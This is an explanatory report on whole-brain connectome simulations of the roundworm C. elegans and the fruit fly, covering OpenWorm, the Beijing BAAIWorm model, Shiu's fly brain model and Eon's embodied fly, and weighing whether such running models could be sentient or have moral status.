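# Simulated worms and flies: what connectome-based models imply about moral status

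## What are connectome simulations, and why would anyone ask whether they matter morally?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A connectome simulation is a computer program that uses such a map to calculate how activity would spread through the nervous system. These simulations drew wide public attention in September 2026. On September 3, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience institute in Virginia, released a connectome of the whole central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). By September 6, according to Gizmodo (2026), a software engineer named Alex Wormuth was training a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game Doom, in a setup that stimulated two of the fly's dopamine neurons whenever the player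 took damage. Within days, other programmers had connected the network to Minecraft, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber (Leong, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026). One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault mentioned that worry in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) but rejected it, writing that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

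Other reactions fell in between. The Hungarian news site Qubit, in *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), assured its readers that no conscious being suffers in any of these projects, but also reported that someone had felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. A New York Times story, which Business Standard reprinted as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), reported that people were wondering whether the flies might be conscious. Wormuth doubted it, but he thought the question was worth asking because something similar may someday exist for the human brain. The blogger Matt Webb, in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), thought the simulated fly was unlikely to feel anything but still had "a nagging feeling of wrongness".

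### Neurons, maps and running models

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to junctions called synapses. There the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that acts on the next neuron. At an excitatory connection the chemical pushes that neuron towards its threshold, and at an inhibitory connection it makes the neuron less likely to spike.

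To make a connectome, researchers preserve the nervous system of a dead animal, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. For FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, Mineault estimates that the corrections took 33 person-years. The map was released in 2024 and contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. It covers only a female's brain. The male map of September 2026 also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow the wiring from the eyes to the neurons that drive the legs and wings.

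The wiring can be written as a matrix, a large table in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses that neuron $j$ makes onto neuron $i$, with a plus sign if the connection is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. Suppose neuron 3 receives 12 synapses from neuron 1, which is excitatory, and 5 from neuron 2, which is inhibitory. Then $A_{31} = 12$ and $A_{32} = -5$. If neurons 1 and 2 fire together and every synapse has the same strength, neuron 3 gets a net push of 7 units. The simplest models assume equal strength because the map gives the number of synapses but not their strengths.

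The matrix is a static file, so to simulate activity a modeller has to add rules for how each neuron gathers charge, loses it and spikes. The program then runs in tiny time steps. At each step it updates the charge of every neuron, finds the ones that have crossed their threshold, and uses the matrix to calculate how their spikes affect the other neurons. A connectome-based model is any model that takes its connections from a connectome, wherever its other parameters come from. If the modeller also links it in a loop to a simulated body and surroundings, so that movement changes what the senses pick up, it is an embodied model.

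The question "Is the fly connectome suffering?" is confused as it stands, because the connectome is a map and not a live recording, as Qubit puts it. If anything here could suffer, it would be a running model.

A running model may still be a poor copy of the animal. People use "simulation" loosely for anything that a computer runs forward in time, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that produced them, while an emulation gets the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model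 would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

Emulation in this sense is a matter of degree, because modellers have to choose the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model qualifies as an emulation from how accurate it is. When they scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, no model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. The field's publicity has claimed more than these results support. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed its head, turned towards a smell and fed. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the press began to talk about uploading consciousness. But a simulation in the strict sense can match outputs such as walking and grooming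 without sharing the fly's internal causes.

### Sentience, moral status and moral weight

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Writers on the fly demos often say "conscious" instead, but they mean different things by it. If the word means having any experience at all, a being that is not conscious cannot be sentient either, and Mineault's denial covers both. Webb reserves "consciousness" for self-awareness, which he treats as a higher test than the ability to feel, so a being could fail that test and still be in pain.

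A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, so the dog is a moral patient. A parked car is not, since scratching it wrongs the owner. In this report, having moral status means being a moral patient. Moral weight is how much a being's interests count against those of others. Somebody might accept that a fly has moral status but give its interests so little weight that almost any human purpose outweighs them.

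Many philosophers rest moral status on sentience, because if nothing can ever feel good or bad to a being, it is hard to say what it stands to lose. Kantians instead tie full moral status to rational agency, the ability to act for reasons, and some philosophers would extend a lesser status to anything that pursues goals of its own. Biocentrists hold that being alive is enough, so that a plant has a claim on us even if it feels nothing. A simulated fly is a program that does not grow, feed or keep itself alive, so a biocentrist has little reason to include it. The agency view is more open to including it, though in most of the September demos the programmer set the goal (solve the cube, hit the notes).

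Webb is uneasy for a different reason. He argues that the connectome comes from a living animal, and that there is a small chance it is an ancestor of some future sentient software. He also worries that people who treat a fly's wiring as a toy will later do the same with a cat's, or a human baby's. He wants people to start practising respect and gratitude now, in small ways, without stopping the demos. This is a reason to care about how people behave around these models even if no model ever feels anything, but it does not make the models moral patients.

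### The argument in three premises

The direct case for concern about a simulated worm or fly is an argument from the animal to the model:

1. The living animal is sentient.
2. The model reproduces whatever makes the animal sentient.
3. Running that process in software is enough for sentience.

If all three hold, the model is sentient while it runs. If sentience is also enough for moral status, the model is a moral patient.

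The argument needs every premise, so doubts about them multiply. Write $P(1)$ for the probability that the animal is sentient, $P(2 \mid 1)$ for the probability that the model captures what matters if the animal is sentient, and $P(3 \mid 1,2)$ for the probability that software suffices if both of those are true. The probability that the whole chain holds is

$$P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2).$$

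Suppose, for illustration, that flies have a 50% chance of being sentient, the model has a 10% chance of having captured the relevant process, and software has a 50% chance of being the right sort of thing to be sentient. The chance that the simulation is sentient would then be $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, or 2.5%. If an experiment proved that flies feel pain, the figure would rise only to 5%, because the other two doubts would remain. Whether a chance that small calls for any care is a further ethical question, and the answer may depend on how many copies are running.

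Even if a premise is false, the model might still be sentient for reasons unrelated to flies. But then its resemblance to a fly would be no evidence of sentience, and there would be no more reason to worry about it than about any other software of similar complexity.

The three premises call for different evidence. Whether the living animal is sentient is a question for experiments on living animals, in which researchers look for markers, observable traits that they take as evidence of sentience. An animal can detect and avoid harmful stimuli without feeling anything, so a worm that recoils from something harmful may be showing only nociception, the detection of such stimuli.

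To judge whether the model reproduces what matters, one has to compare its activity with recordings from real neurons and list what the modellers left out. The September demos do badly on this count. Arie Matsliah, a research scientist at Princeton, told the New York Times that they do not account for the complex interactions between neurons, muscles and other systems in a real fly, and that their makers fill some of the gaps "with things that are not biological". Mineault judged that most of the demos whose source he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demo's author said that it was overtrained on a single track and does not work on others. In some other projects, Mineault writes, a flexible trained program sits on top of the connectome and the connectome is irrelevant.

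Nobody knows which features of a fly's nervous system would make it sentient, if any do. A model could reproduce 95% of the fly's neural activity and still lack whatever features matter for sentience, or reproduce far less and have them. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs central and unresolved, but by "faithful" they mean that it reproduces the brain's activity and behaviour, and their report does not discuss consciousness.

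Whether software can feel depends on whether feeling comes from how a process is organised or from its substrate, the physical material in which it runs, such as living cells or silicon chips. No recording from a fly will settle this. Behaviour won't settle it either, because a perfect emulation of a fly would flinch, learn and groom exactly as the fly does, whichever answer is true.

The three judgements are also not independent, which is why the formula above uses conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks fairly simple information processing is enough for feeling will find it easier to believe that the fly, the model and the software are all sentient. Someone who thinks flies feel because they are living bodies that must keep themselves fed and intact should be more confident that the fly is sentient and less confident that the program is.

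The public denials in September 2026 mostly concerned the quality of the models. Qubit's reason was that developers decide how sensory information enters the network and how activity becomes movement, using simplified models that capture a fraction of what neurons do. Mineault's reasons were also technical. These are good reasons to doubt today's hobby projects, but they have little bearing on whether a real fly feels pain or whether a much better model could, and they will become weaker as the models improve.

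### Why worms and flies

The argument requires an animal that researchers have both mapped completely and modelled as a whole, and there are very few. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed five organisms in September 2025: the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the larval zebrafish, the mouse and the human. Only the worm and the fly had complete maps showing individual synapses. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connectomes of about ten individual animals. For the adult fly, there are maps of the female brain, the male brain and nerve cord, and, more recently, the female brain and nerve cord.

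Fly models cover the entire adult brain and have correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits respond. Worm models link simulated neurons to a simulated body and environment and reproduce basic behaviours, though they vary in how much of the nervous system they include.

It is harder to show that no other adult animal qualifies. The 2025 review did not cover bees, ants or many other species that neuroscientists study. Троицкий вариант — Наука lists only the worm and the fruit fly larva as fully described before the adult fly brain in 2024. This is consistent with the worm and the fly being the only adult animals that qualify, but does not prove it. The larval zebrafish is the most likely to come next, though its map would not be of an adult. Researchers have imaged its whole brain several times, but in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map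 as upcoming.

With larger animals, the difficulty lies in a different premise. Few people doubt that mice feel pain. But by the time of the 2025 review, the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons. Human sentience is not in doubt, but a complete connectome of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is far out of reach. The most complete models that exist are of the worm and the fly, but scientists and philosophers still dispute whether these animals feel anything.

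## How closely do simulations reproduce the worm C. elegans?

In December 2024 a team in Beijing published a model of *C. elegans* that links simulations of the worm's nervous system, its body and the liquid around it. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag path towards food. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it a significant advance, although biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986.

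### The animal and its wiring

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The male has about 80 more, mainly for mating. With this small nervous system, a worm can crawl forwards and backwards, follow chemical and temperature gradients, sleep, and learn to avoid a chemical it has encountered alongside something harmful.

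John White and colleagues in Cambridge spent more than a decade producing the first wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system, tracing the neurons by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, pores that let electric current flow directly between cells. The diagram combined pieces of five animals, including a larva and a male. In 2019 another team remapped both sexes, corrected errors and estimated the strength of each connection from the number of tissue slices it spanned. No single diagram is correct for every worm. In two hermaphrodites of the same age, mostly the same neurons touch, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ.

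Researchers think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. Most seem to send graded signals, releasing more transmitter as their voltage rises, so a model in which every neuron waits for a threshold and then fires suits the worm badly. Detailed worm models track each neuron's voltage continuously instead. A typical equation for the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ is

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = \sum_k g_{ik}\,(E_k - V_i) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,s(V_j)\,(E_{ij} - V_i) + \sum_j G_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i).$$

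$C_i$ is the neuron's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers its ion channels, pores that let particular charged atoms through. Channels of type $k$ pull the voltage towards $E_k$ with a strength $g_{ik}$ that changes with the voltage. The second sum covers chemical synapses. For each synapse, $s(V_j)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron's voltage rises, and $E_{ij}$ determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The third sum covers gap junctions.

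A connectome shows which of the $w_{ij}$ and $G_{ij}$ are nonzero and roughly how large they are. Most problems with worm models arise because the rest has to come from other experiments or guesswork: the ion channels, the release curve $s$ and, if one has only the images, which synapses excite and which inhibit.

### OpenWorm

On New Year's Day 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, noticed the tweet. By early 2011 the two had started a project called OpenWorm and begun working with Russian researchers who had already built a simulated worm.

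According to OpenWorm's history, earlier groups in Oregon and Tokyo planned complete models in the late 1990s but finished neither. Around 2004, a group in Hiroshima built a virtual worm that backed away when poked on the head. Nobody had measured the strengths of the neural connections, so the group used machine learning to generate them.

In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described the project's aim as a framework for a family of worm models. Researchers could, for example, swap a simple neuron for a detailed one to see which pieces of biology the worm's behaviour depends on. They held that a model has to behave exactly like a worm, but that this is not enough, because a program could copy the movements with none of the underlying biology. They also discussed a test proposed by the computer scientist David Harel, in which an expert chooses the conditions and measurements,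 receives unlabelled data from real and simulated worms, and tries to tell which is which. The OpenWorm project did not plan to run this test itself, and the behaviour database it relied on covered only worms browsing on a layer of bacteria.

OpenWorm's core is two programs, c302 and Sibernetic. The first calculates the activity of the neurons and muscles. The second represents the body and the surrounding liquid as about 100,000 particles and calculates how they push on one another when muscles contract. By 2018 c302 could drive Sibernetic, and the simulated worm moved. But the modellers set the neurons' starting dynamics by hand, and nothing that happened to the body could affect the neurons. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, judged the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Researchers measure the currents through a cell's ion channels by attaching an electrode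 to the cell, a technique called patch clamping. Such data existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so OpenWorm had to estimate the others from related channels in other species.

The simulated neurons have not become much more realistic since then. According to its draft roadmap of February, OpenWorm (2026) simulates 95 muscles and 302 neurons, which have different connections but the same electrical properties. Its volunteers report that runs of 15 milliseconds produce movement, with speed, body curvature and wave frequency within 15% of those of real worms. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because a swimming worm takes roughly half a second to complete a stroke, so 15 milliseconds covers only about 3% of one, and the same roadmap lists the project's tool for automatically comparing movement as broken.

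The volunteers hoped to add feedback from the body to the neurons by December 2026, so that the simulated worm would back away from a tap. They named this milestone "The Worm Can Feel and Modulate". "Feel" here means that strain on the simulated skin changes the activity of touch neurons, and the roadmap contains no claim about experience.

OpenWorm remains unfinished partly because measurements are missing and partly because it is short of people. It raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014. In 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central source of funding. In 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions* still described two critical maintainer roles as vacant.

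### The Beijing model

Lei Ma's team, with Mengdi Zhao as lead author, built BAAIWorm on OpenWorm's neuron shapes and body model and published it in *Nature Computational Science*. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's announcement, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 simulated neurons, as does the blogger ccli (2025) in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*. That is 45% of the nervous system, and Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of an animal's neurons.

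The team divided each of those 136 neurons into compartments less than two micrometres long, so that the voltage can differ from one part of a branch to another, and used 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of the simulated neurons, chosen to represent sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons, against patch-clamp recordings from real ones. They grouped the rest by function and set their parameters on the assumption that neurons in the same group have similar electrical properties.

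The connectome then determined which neurons in the model connect, and an optimisation program adjusted quantities such as the strength and delay of each connection until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging recordings from living worms. In calcium imaging, a fluorescent protein glows when calcium enters an active neuron. The program did not strictly have to match the known transmitter of every neuron, so a synapse in the model may act differently from its counterpart in the worm.

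The team compared the network with the worm using a correlation matrix, a table that shows how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). The mean squared error between the simulated and recorded tables was 0.076, so a typical entry was off by roughly 0.28, the square root of that error, on a scale 2 units long. The match is fair, but the test is lenient, because two networks can have the same correlations and still differ from moment to moment, and because the team had already tuned the connections to reproduce recorded activity.

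The simulated body has 96 muscles and consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra. Once it is running, the model repeats a cycle:

1. The concentration of food in the liquid around the worm provides the input to its sensory neurons.
2. The network calculates how that input changes the voltages of all its neurons.
3. The motor neurons' activity makes muscles contract, and the body bends.
4. The bending body pushes against the liquid, which pushes back with thrust and drag, and the worm moves.
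5. The food concentration at the new position becomes the next input.

This feedback, which OpenWorm lacked, makes BAAIWorm an embodied model and lets the simulated worm zigzag towards the food. The simulated worm does not learn, as ccli complains, and Zanichelli and colleagues list behaviours beyond food-seeking as future work. The BAAIWorm team has not shown it recoiling from something harmful or learning to avoid it, the behaviours most relevant to whether a worm can suffer.

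The team also removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model. Each time, the overall pattern of activity broke down and forward movement got worse, so the zigzag does depend on the network. This is only weak evidence that the network works like the worm's, because removing a whole class of connections would badly impair almost any network, and because other researchers have trained a network with the worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk.

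### Other models and missing measurements

Some models include more neurons in less detail and reproduce a wider range of movements. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) connects 279 neurons to muscles and a body, and forces on the body in turn alter the neurons' activity. A later University of Washington thesis, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, introduced software for building such models from interchangeable parts. Its example model uses the complete connectome and reproduces forward and backward movement, turns and avoidance when the modeller stimulates the right neurons at the right time.

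Another model has 302 neurons with several compartments each and 6,702 synapses, but no body. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* counts a behaviour as one the worm "performs" when most of the neurons known to be involved in it are strongly active, which is a much weaker standard than moving a body through liquid.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled calcium imaging from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict the next moment of activity from the moments before. The networks predicted about 20 to 30 steps ahead, at 0.7 seconds a step. Doubling the training data cut the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from that trend that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation in the strict sense,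 forecasting the worm's activity without modeling its ion channels, synapses, senses or body.

Much about the worm's nervous system has not been measured. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no large dataset records at least 90% of a worm's neurons at once. One of the bigger efforts recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 images a second, which is too slow to catch fast changes. The properties of ion channels and synapses are only partly known for large parts of the nervous system, and wiring maps often miss gap junctions. None of the simulations they review includes neuropeptides, chemical signals that can travel outside the wiring. Researchers also rarely have the wiring and the activity of the same animal.

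### What the slow progress shows

In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project within about two years, and the problem is still open. In HOLO's *Claire L. Evans Is Not Losing Any Sleep over AGI* (2025), the writer Claire L. Evans called "Artificial Worm Intelligence" a "distant impossibility". She was partly joking, but the remark points to a serious inference that if nobody can copy 302 neurons after decades of trying, copying a fly or a human looks hopeless.

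The usual explanation is that the attempts failed because they lacked data. Michael Skuhersky, who works on simulating the worm himself, argues in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) that the early projects had data on how the neurons connect but not on how they behave. For decades, researchers could measure that behavior only by patch clamping, which is feasible for about three neurons at a time. Computing power was not the obstacle, at least in recent years. Zanichelli and colleagues write that ordinary consumer hardware can run a worm simulation. The lack of data is evident in the models. OpenWorm gave every neuron the same properties, and the Beijing team, with much better tools, could check only five neurons against single-cell recordings.

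The failures so far do little to settle whether emulation is possible, because researchers would have failed by now whether it is impossible or just requires measurements they are only beginning to collect. But the failures are strong evidence that a wiring diagram and a fast computer are not enough, since otherwise someone would probably have emulated the worm years ago.

Still, the reply remains unproven. A team had found a way to image all the worm's neurons at once by 2014, but more than a decade later there is still no emulation. This may be partly because the data are scattered across laboratories in different formats and no single group has all the necessary skills. Emulation may also require something that nobody plans to measure.

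An experiment that Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 could help to distinguish between these explanations. They would systematically stimulate the worm's neurons to work out how each one turns its inputs into outputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built on those data predicted how new worms respond to new stimuli, the sceptics would be wrong about the worm. If it failed, lack of data would be a much less plausible explanation, though modellers could still add more detail and try again.

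The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, accept that worm simulation has only recently begun to work, and imperfectly, but warn that dwelling on it gives a misleading picture of progress towards brain emulation. Some of their more encouraging examples are simulations of tens of billions of neurons on thousands of processors. If Skuhersky is right, these are not relevant, because they show progress in computing power, and the worm modellers already had enough of that. Their other examples, such as better microscopes and recordings of neural activity, are more relevant. In the same Asterisk article, Skuhersky says that the whole-brain fruit fly model, which has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, also lacks good data on how structure relates to function.

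## How do the whole-brain fruit fly models work, and what can they do?

The best-known model of the adult fruit fly's brain describes each neuron far more crudely than the Beijing worm model does. Every simulated neuron has the same electrical properties, and the modellers fitted only one number themselves. The model still predicted many of the neurons that cause a living fly to extend its mouthparts in response to sugar. Eon Systems later built its "uploaded" fly around this model.

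### The maps

FlyWire, a map of a female fruit fly's brain, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process vision.

FlyWire maps only the brain, so it cuts off the roughly 1,300 descending neurons that run to the ventral nerve cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, presents a single map of a female fly's brain and cord. The map has about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 20,000 in the cord, with about 1,800 ascending neurons carrying signals back up. Cells that drive muscles and glands are influenced mostly by sense organs in the same part of the body, through short feedback loops. If this is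 right, a model of the brain alone omits the circuits that handle much of the fly's moment-to-moment control. The male map also includes the cord.

Published neuron counts for the same fly brain can differ by more than 10,000, mainly because researchers released the map in stages. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, an earlier release of FlyWire had 127,978 neurons. The visual areas were about 80% complete at that point, and most of the missing cells were light receptors. News reports that describe a fly model with "125,000 neurons" or "140,000" are usually about the same fly.

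A fly synapse typically has one sending site and several receiving neurons, and FlyWire counts each pair of sender and receiver separately. Software detected about 130 million such pairs in the female brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach 94% of the sending ends to a proofread neuron, but only 45% of the receiving ends, because many of those sit on tiny twigs that nobody has yet joined to their branches. The 54.5 million synapses are the pairs in which both neurons are proofread. The male map's total of 125 million synaptic connections therefore doesn't show that males have twice as many synapses as females. In their own analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues also ignored any connection between two neurons with fewer than five synapses, because the software sometimes detects a synapse where there is none. This left 2.7 million connections.

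### A brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the earlier FlyWire release into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, simplified cells that add up their inputs, leak charge and spike when they reach a threshold. The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows the equation

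$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}.$$

$V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts, the level to which an undisturbed neuron returns. $T$ is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly charge leaks away. $g_i$ is the input from other neurons. Each time neuron $j$ spikes, $g_i$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$0.275 \text{ mV} \times A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the signed number of synapses from the connectome matrix, and then fades over several milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52 and stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds.

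In the earlier matrix example, neuron 3 received a net input of 7 synapses, which would add about 1.9 millivolts to $g_3$ in this model. Because the input fades while the voltage is still climbing, the voltage would rise by only about 0.3 millivolts. A resting neuron would need input from roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once to reach its threshold.

The model uses the same equation and constants for every cell. Most of the constants come from earlier measurements and models of flies. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the electron microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The only number they fitted themselves was the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they chose so that the sugar taste neurons, spiking 100 times a second, would drive one particular motor neuron to about 80% of its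 maximum.

Neurons in this model have a resting firing rate of zero, so none fire until a researcher stimulates some of them. Although the model includes the whole brain, nearly all of its neurons stay silent in a typical run. When the sugar-sensing neurons spiked 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fired, or fewer than 0.4%.

### How the team tested it

Shiu and colleagues focused on feeding because the map contains the whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the mouth's motor neurons. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment, so the researchers used MN9's firing as a stand-in for proboscis extension.

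Sugar makes MN9 fire in the model, but this is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the team had set the constant to produce that result. A control provides stronger evidence, since MN9 fired in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random among the connections. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight made MN9 fire. Living flies need five of the ten types to feed normally on sugar, and the model clearly identified three of those five.

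In a broader test, the team used flies engineered so that red light switches on chosen neurons. They tested 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, with ten flies per type, and watched for the proboscis to lift. Ten of the 11 types that the model had predicted would trigger the movement did so, as did four of the 95 that it had predicted would not.

Some of the model's predictions were new to biologists. They had thought that one group of taste neurons, known by the receptor Ir94e, attracted flies to low salt. In the model these neurons inhibited MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. In living flies, activating them reduced proboscis extension towards a weak sugar solution but did not stop it towards a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped extension towards both solutions, as the model predicted. Another group later used the model to find neurons that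 regulate walking when a fly meets food.

Grooming was a more independent check, since the model's fitted constant came from feeding. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch neurons there make the front legs brush them clean. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of these neurons in the model, and it identified members of each group of neurons that biologists already knew to be critical to the response. The model also predicted that only one of two kinds of touch neuron would strongly excite one of those critical cells, and recordings from living flies confirmed it. That kind connects directly to the cell with 103 synapses and the other kind with 78, so the direct connections alone would suggest that both excite it.

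These tests are good evidence that wiring and transmitter type determine much of how simple reflex-like circuits behave. The model does worse where the real brain is active at rest, because it has no resting activity. For example, one cell type that triggers proboscis extension in real flies probably works by silencing an inhibitory neuron, which is already silent in the model. Shiu and colleagues also expect poor results for circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulators.

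Changing the fitted constant by 30% in either direction lowered the accuracy only slightly, to between 85 and 88%. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the team treated it as excitatory, bitter taste no longer inhibited feeding, and false alarms in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

### What the 91% and 95% measure

When Eon Systems presented its embodied fly to the public, its chief executive said it had "91% behavior accuracy". Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said in an announcement, reposted by Human Progress, that the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Readers could easily take these figures to mean that the virtual fly does 91 or 95% of what a real fly does.

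The 91% matches the share of 164 testable predictions in Shiu and colleagues' paper that agreed with experiments. A typical prediction was whether a certain cell type responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. All of them concerned the brain model without a body. The 95% probably comes from the screen of 106 cell types, in which the model was right 101 times.

The screen was also an easy test to score well on. Only 14 of the 106 types made flies lift the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. More impressively, the model identified ten of the 14 with only one false positive. Shiu and colleagues report that agreement falls to 84% when they leave out the screen.

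Neither figure measures how closely the simulated neurons' activity resembles a real fly's. Yet Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* reported, citing Eon, that the system matched the firing of real fly neurons with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues write that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to interpret only broad differences between conditions.

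### Models that learn

In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system using the wiring from a connectome, then trained the model on a task to fill in what the map leaves unknown. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, they built 50 such models and required each to see as keenly as a fly. When the models processed simple movies, activity in their motion-detecting pathway agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies of living flies. For example, the models correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion.

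The team did not train the models to copy those recordings, so the agreement suggests that the wiring and the task together leave few ways for the circuit to work. But it is weaker evidence than Shiu's for what wiring alone can do. Shiu and colleagues note that models of this kind need a clearly defined task and have far more adjustable parameters, 734 in one example compared with one in their own model. A task for the whole fly would be much harder to define than one for a motion detector.

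Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier at Stanford have compared connectome-based predictions with their own recordings from the visual system. The models mostly predicted correctly whether a neuron preferred light or dark spots, but they were less reliable about details. For example, the recordings did not support the models' assumption that larger neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field. Cells that shared some of their wiring did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such a simulation gives a "sketch" of what a brain area does, and that some papers read too much into single neurons.

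Turaga's group also built a virtual fly that uses no connectome. The model, which Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2025, is a detailed simulated body that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial neural network trained by machine learning. A virtual fly can therefore move like a real one without sharing any of its wiring. Turaga hopes to replace the artificial network with the connectome of the brain and nerve cord, a plan he admits "sounds a little crazy".

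### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems built its virtual fly by joining Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 independent joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly (*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, 2026). Philip Shiu was on the Eon team. The company's video shows simulated neurons flickering beside the virtual fly.

The program alternates between simulating the brain and simulating the body. If virtual dust builds up on the antennae, the program activates the antennal touch neurons in the brain model and calculates how the brain responds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's team selected, translates it into a command such as "groom", and simulates the body for 15 milliseconds. The body's new position and surroundings determine the next sensory input to the brain model. Eon concedes that an exchange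 every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

The team had to invent the most when translating brain activity into body movement. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. Eon used a handful with known roles: two that steer, one that sets forward speed, one type for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. How strongly each should affect the body is unknown, and the team set these values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily.

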